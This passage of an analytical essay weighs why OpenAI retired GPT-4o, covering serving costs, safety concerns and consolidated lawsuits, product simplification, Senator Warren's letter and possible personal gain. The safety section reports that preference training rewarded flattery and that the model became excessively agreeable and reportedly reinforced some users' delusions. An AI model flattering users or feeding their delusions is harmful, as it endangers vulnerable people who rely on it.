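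All these sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's losses. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites an estimated loss of $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $125 million a day. Even the highest cost in the table would equal little more than half a day's losses. The campaigners' claim that OpenAI retired GPT-4o to hide how fast it was spending money is therefore implausible.

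OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.5 also weakens the cost explanation. In August 2025 Altman limited that model to the most expensive individual plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs", yet OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT four months longer than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 may have had so few users that its total cost was lower, but cost per user evidently didn't decide which model OpenAI retired first.

OpenAI could also have charged more for GPT-4o. The campaigners proposed a paid add-on with a basic limit of 50,000 tokens a day. On the assumptions above, hardware would cost about $7 a month for a subscriber who used the whole allowance, and upkeep would add about $4 if there were 100,000 subscribers. Many of these users would probably have paid $11 a month, so cost alone does not explain why OpenAI offered no such plan.

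### Safety and the lawsuits

OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Altman had already said publicly in October that some users loved GPT-4o but that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

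The week before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that GPT-4o put engagement ahead of safety. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. The model was the default in the world's most popular chatbot for more than a year, so its share of these cases does not by itself show that it was unusually dangerous.

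OpenAI's training of the model provides better evidence. The company showed users pairs of answers and trained GPT-4o on their preferences, which can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively agreeable. Some users nevertheless credit GPT-4o with keeping them alive. One man told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. The same warmth could help one person and reinforce another's delusions, so both kinds of account can be true.

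OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the safety explanation. It kept selling access to GPT-4o for six months after restoring it, and it left older versions in the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were already using those versions to rebuild their companions. A company that thought the model acutely dangerous would have acted faster. But OpenAI may not have considered the risk an emergency and still judged it serious enough to end access in the app, where vulnerable people were most likely to use the model. It also had a legal reason not to call its product unsafe while defending lawsuits.

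Safety and profit may have favoured the same decision. Under the first set of assumptions in the table, retiring GPT-4o costs OpenAI about $31 million a year more than it saves. Retirement would still be profitable if it reduced future legal costs by more than that, although it could not undo claims over past harm. If safety was the main reason, the mission-only rule applied, but OpenAI described the retirement as an ordinary product decision in its announcement.

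The more troubling evidence about profit comes from before the retirement. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI made daily and weekly user return rates its decisive measures of success, and that managers overrode an internal team's warning about a sycophantic update. If the report is accurate, OpenAI put growth ahead of users' welfare when it tuned GPT-4o, and retiring the model partly corrected that mistake.

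### A simpler range of models

Willison explains that one aim of GPT-5 was to remove ChatGPT's confusing menu of models. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o, removed GPT-5.1 a month later, and then announced the end of o3 and GPT-4.5. It said that o3 and GPT-4.5 had limited use and that it wanted to serve its newer models better. GPT-4o's retirement was therefore part of a routine, and no special motive is needed to explain it.

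This explanation also fits the decision to leave older versions in the API, where they don't clutter ChatGPT's menu. It explains less well why OpenAI refused to make an exception for GPT-4o. ChatGPT already had a setting that hid additional models from users who did not want them, and OpenAI could have hidden GPT-4o the same way. Altman had also made a specific promise about GPT-4o. However, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini received the same short notice of 15 days.

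### The argument from Senator Warren's letter

Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement. She asked for answers by 13 February, the day OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Some campaigners see these coincidences as a sign that OpenAI retired GPT-4o to improve its finances under political pressure.

Warren's letter concerns OpenAI's spending commitments and its requests for government support, and does not mention GPT-4o or model retirements. Her most relevant question was whether any ChatGPT subscription was profitable on 1 January 2026, and nothing OpenAI did in February could have changed the answer. She also asked about future profits, but saving a few million dollars would have made no visible difference to a company with about $1.4 trillion in spending commitments.

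Warren's deadline cannot explain the retirement date, because OpenAI had already chosen that date for retiring GPT-5. The Journal reported that staff had worked on how to announce GPT-4o's retirement in a way that respected users, so the decision was unlikely to have been made overnight. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and Warren allowed about two weeks for a reply, so once the letter and the announcement fell a day apart, the retirement date and her deadline were likely to be close too.

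The notice to developers on 18 November is stronger evidence for OpenAI's critics. Three weeks after Altman said there were no plans to retire GPT-4o, OpenAI scheduled the matching API version for removal four days after what became the retirement date in ChatGPT. Managers may already have been considering a full withdrawal, in which case subscribers who stayed through the holidays had a misleading impression of OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI often retires models from the app and the API separately, so the notice does not prove that it had already decided to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

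### Whether any leader gained

Altman might receive shares in OpenAI in future. In the last row of the table, the most favourable to retirement, OpenAI gains about $14 million a year. If investors value each dollar of annual profit at $30, as in the earlier example, the company's value rises by about $420 million. If Altman later received 1% of the company, his share of that increase would be about $4 million, a thousandth of his estimated fortune. Under the first set of assumptions, the retirement would make his shares worth less.

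Altman's stakes in suppliers give him no better reason. The 93 machines in the first estimate would use about a megawatt of electricity, which is trivial compared with the 50 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement with Helion. Moving all of GPT-4o's remaining users to Cerebras chips might have cost OpenAI about $10 million a year, or 0.1% of its existing deal with Cerebras, a company in which Altman held only a small stake.

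A higher valuation before a listing would benefit Brockman more, since he owns about 3.5% of OpenAI. He would gain about $15 million in the most favourable case and lose about $32 million on the first set of assumptions. Both amounts are trivial compared with his $30 billion stake. Reducing the risk of further lawsuits might have reassured investors before OpenAI raised money in March 2026 or filed for a listing in June. That could be worth far more than the saving on hardware, but every shareholder would benefit in proportion to their stake.

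### Which explanations the record supports

The table shows how the main facts bear on each explanation.

| Fact | Serving cost | Safety | Simpler product | Personal gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four other models left ChatGPT the same day | For | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| Officials reportedly found GPT-4o's harms hard to contain | Neutral | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| Older versions stayed in the API | Neutral | Against | For | Neutral |
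| GPT-4.5, which needed many GPUs, stayed four months longer | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| OpenAI offered no paid add-on for GPT-4o | Against | For | For | Neutral |

The best-supported explanation for GPT-4o's retirement is that OpenAI routinely retires little-used models. OpenAI most likely made no exception for GPT-4o, despite vocal demands from its users, because of safety concerns and legal risk. This second explanation is less certain because it relies heavily on one newspaper's account of internal meetings. Serving cost may have contributed, especially if hardware was scarce, but it was probably not decisive. Nothing in the public record suggests that Altman or Brockman retired GPT-4o for personal gain.

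The internal proposal to retire GPT-4o is the document most likely to change this assessment, because it would show the date and the estimates of cost, cancellations and harm. If it dealt mainly with savings and treated users' losses as unimportant, it would support the profit claim. If managers had approved it before Altman said in late October 2025 that OpenAI had no plans to retire the model, his statement would have been false. Plaintiffs in the consolidated lawsuits may be the first outsiders to see it, through discovery.
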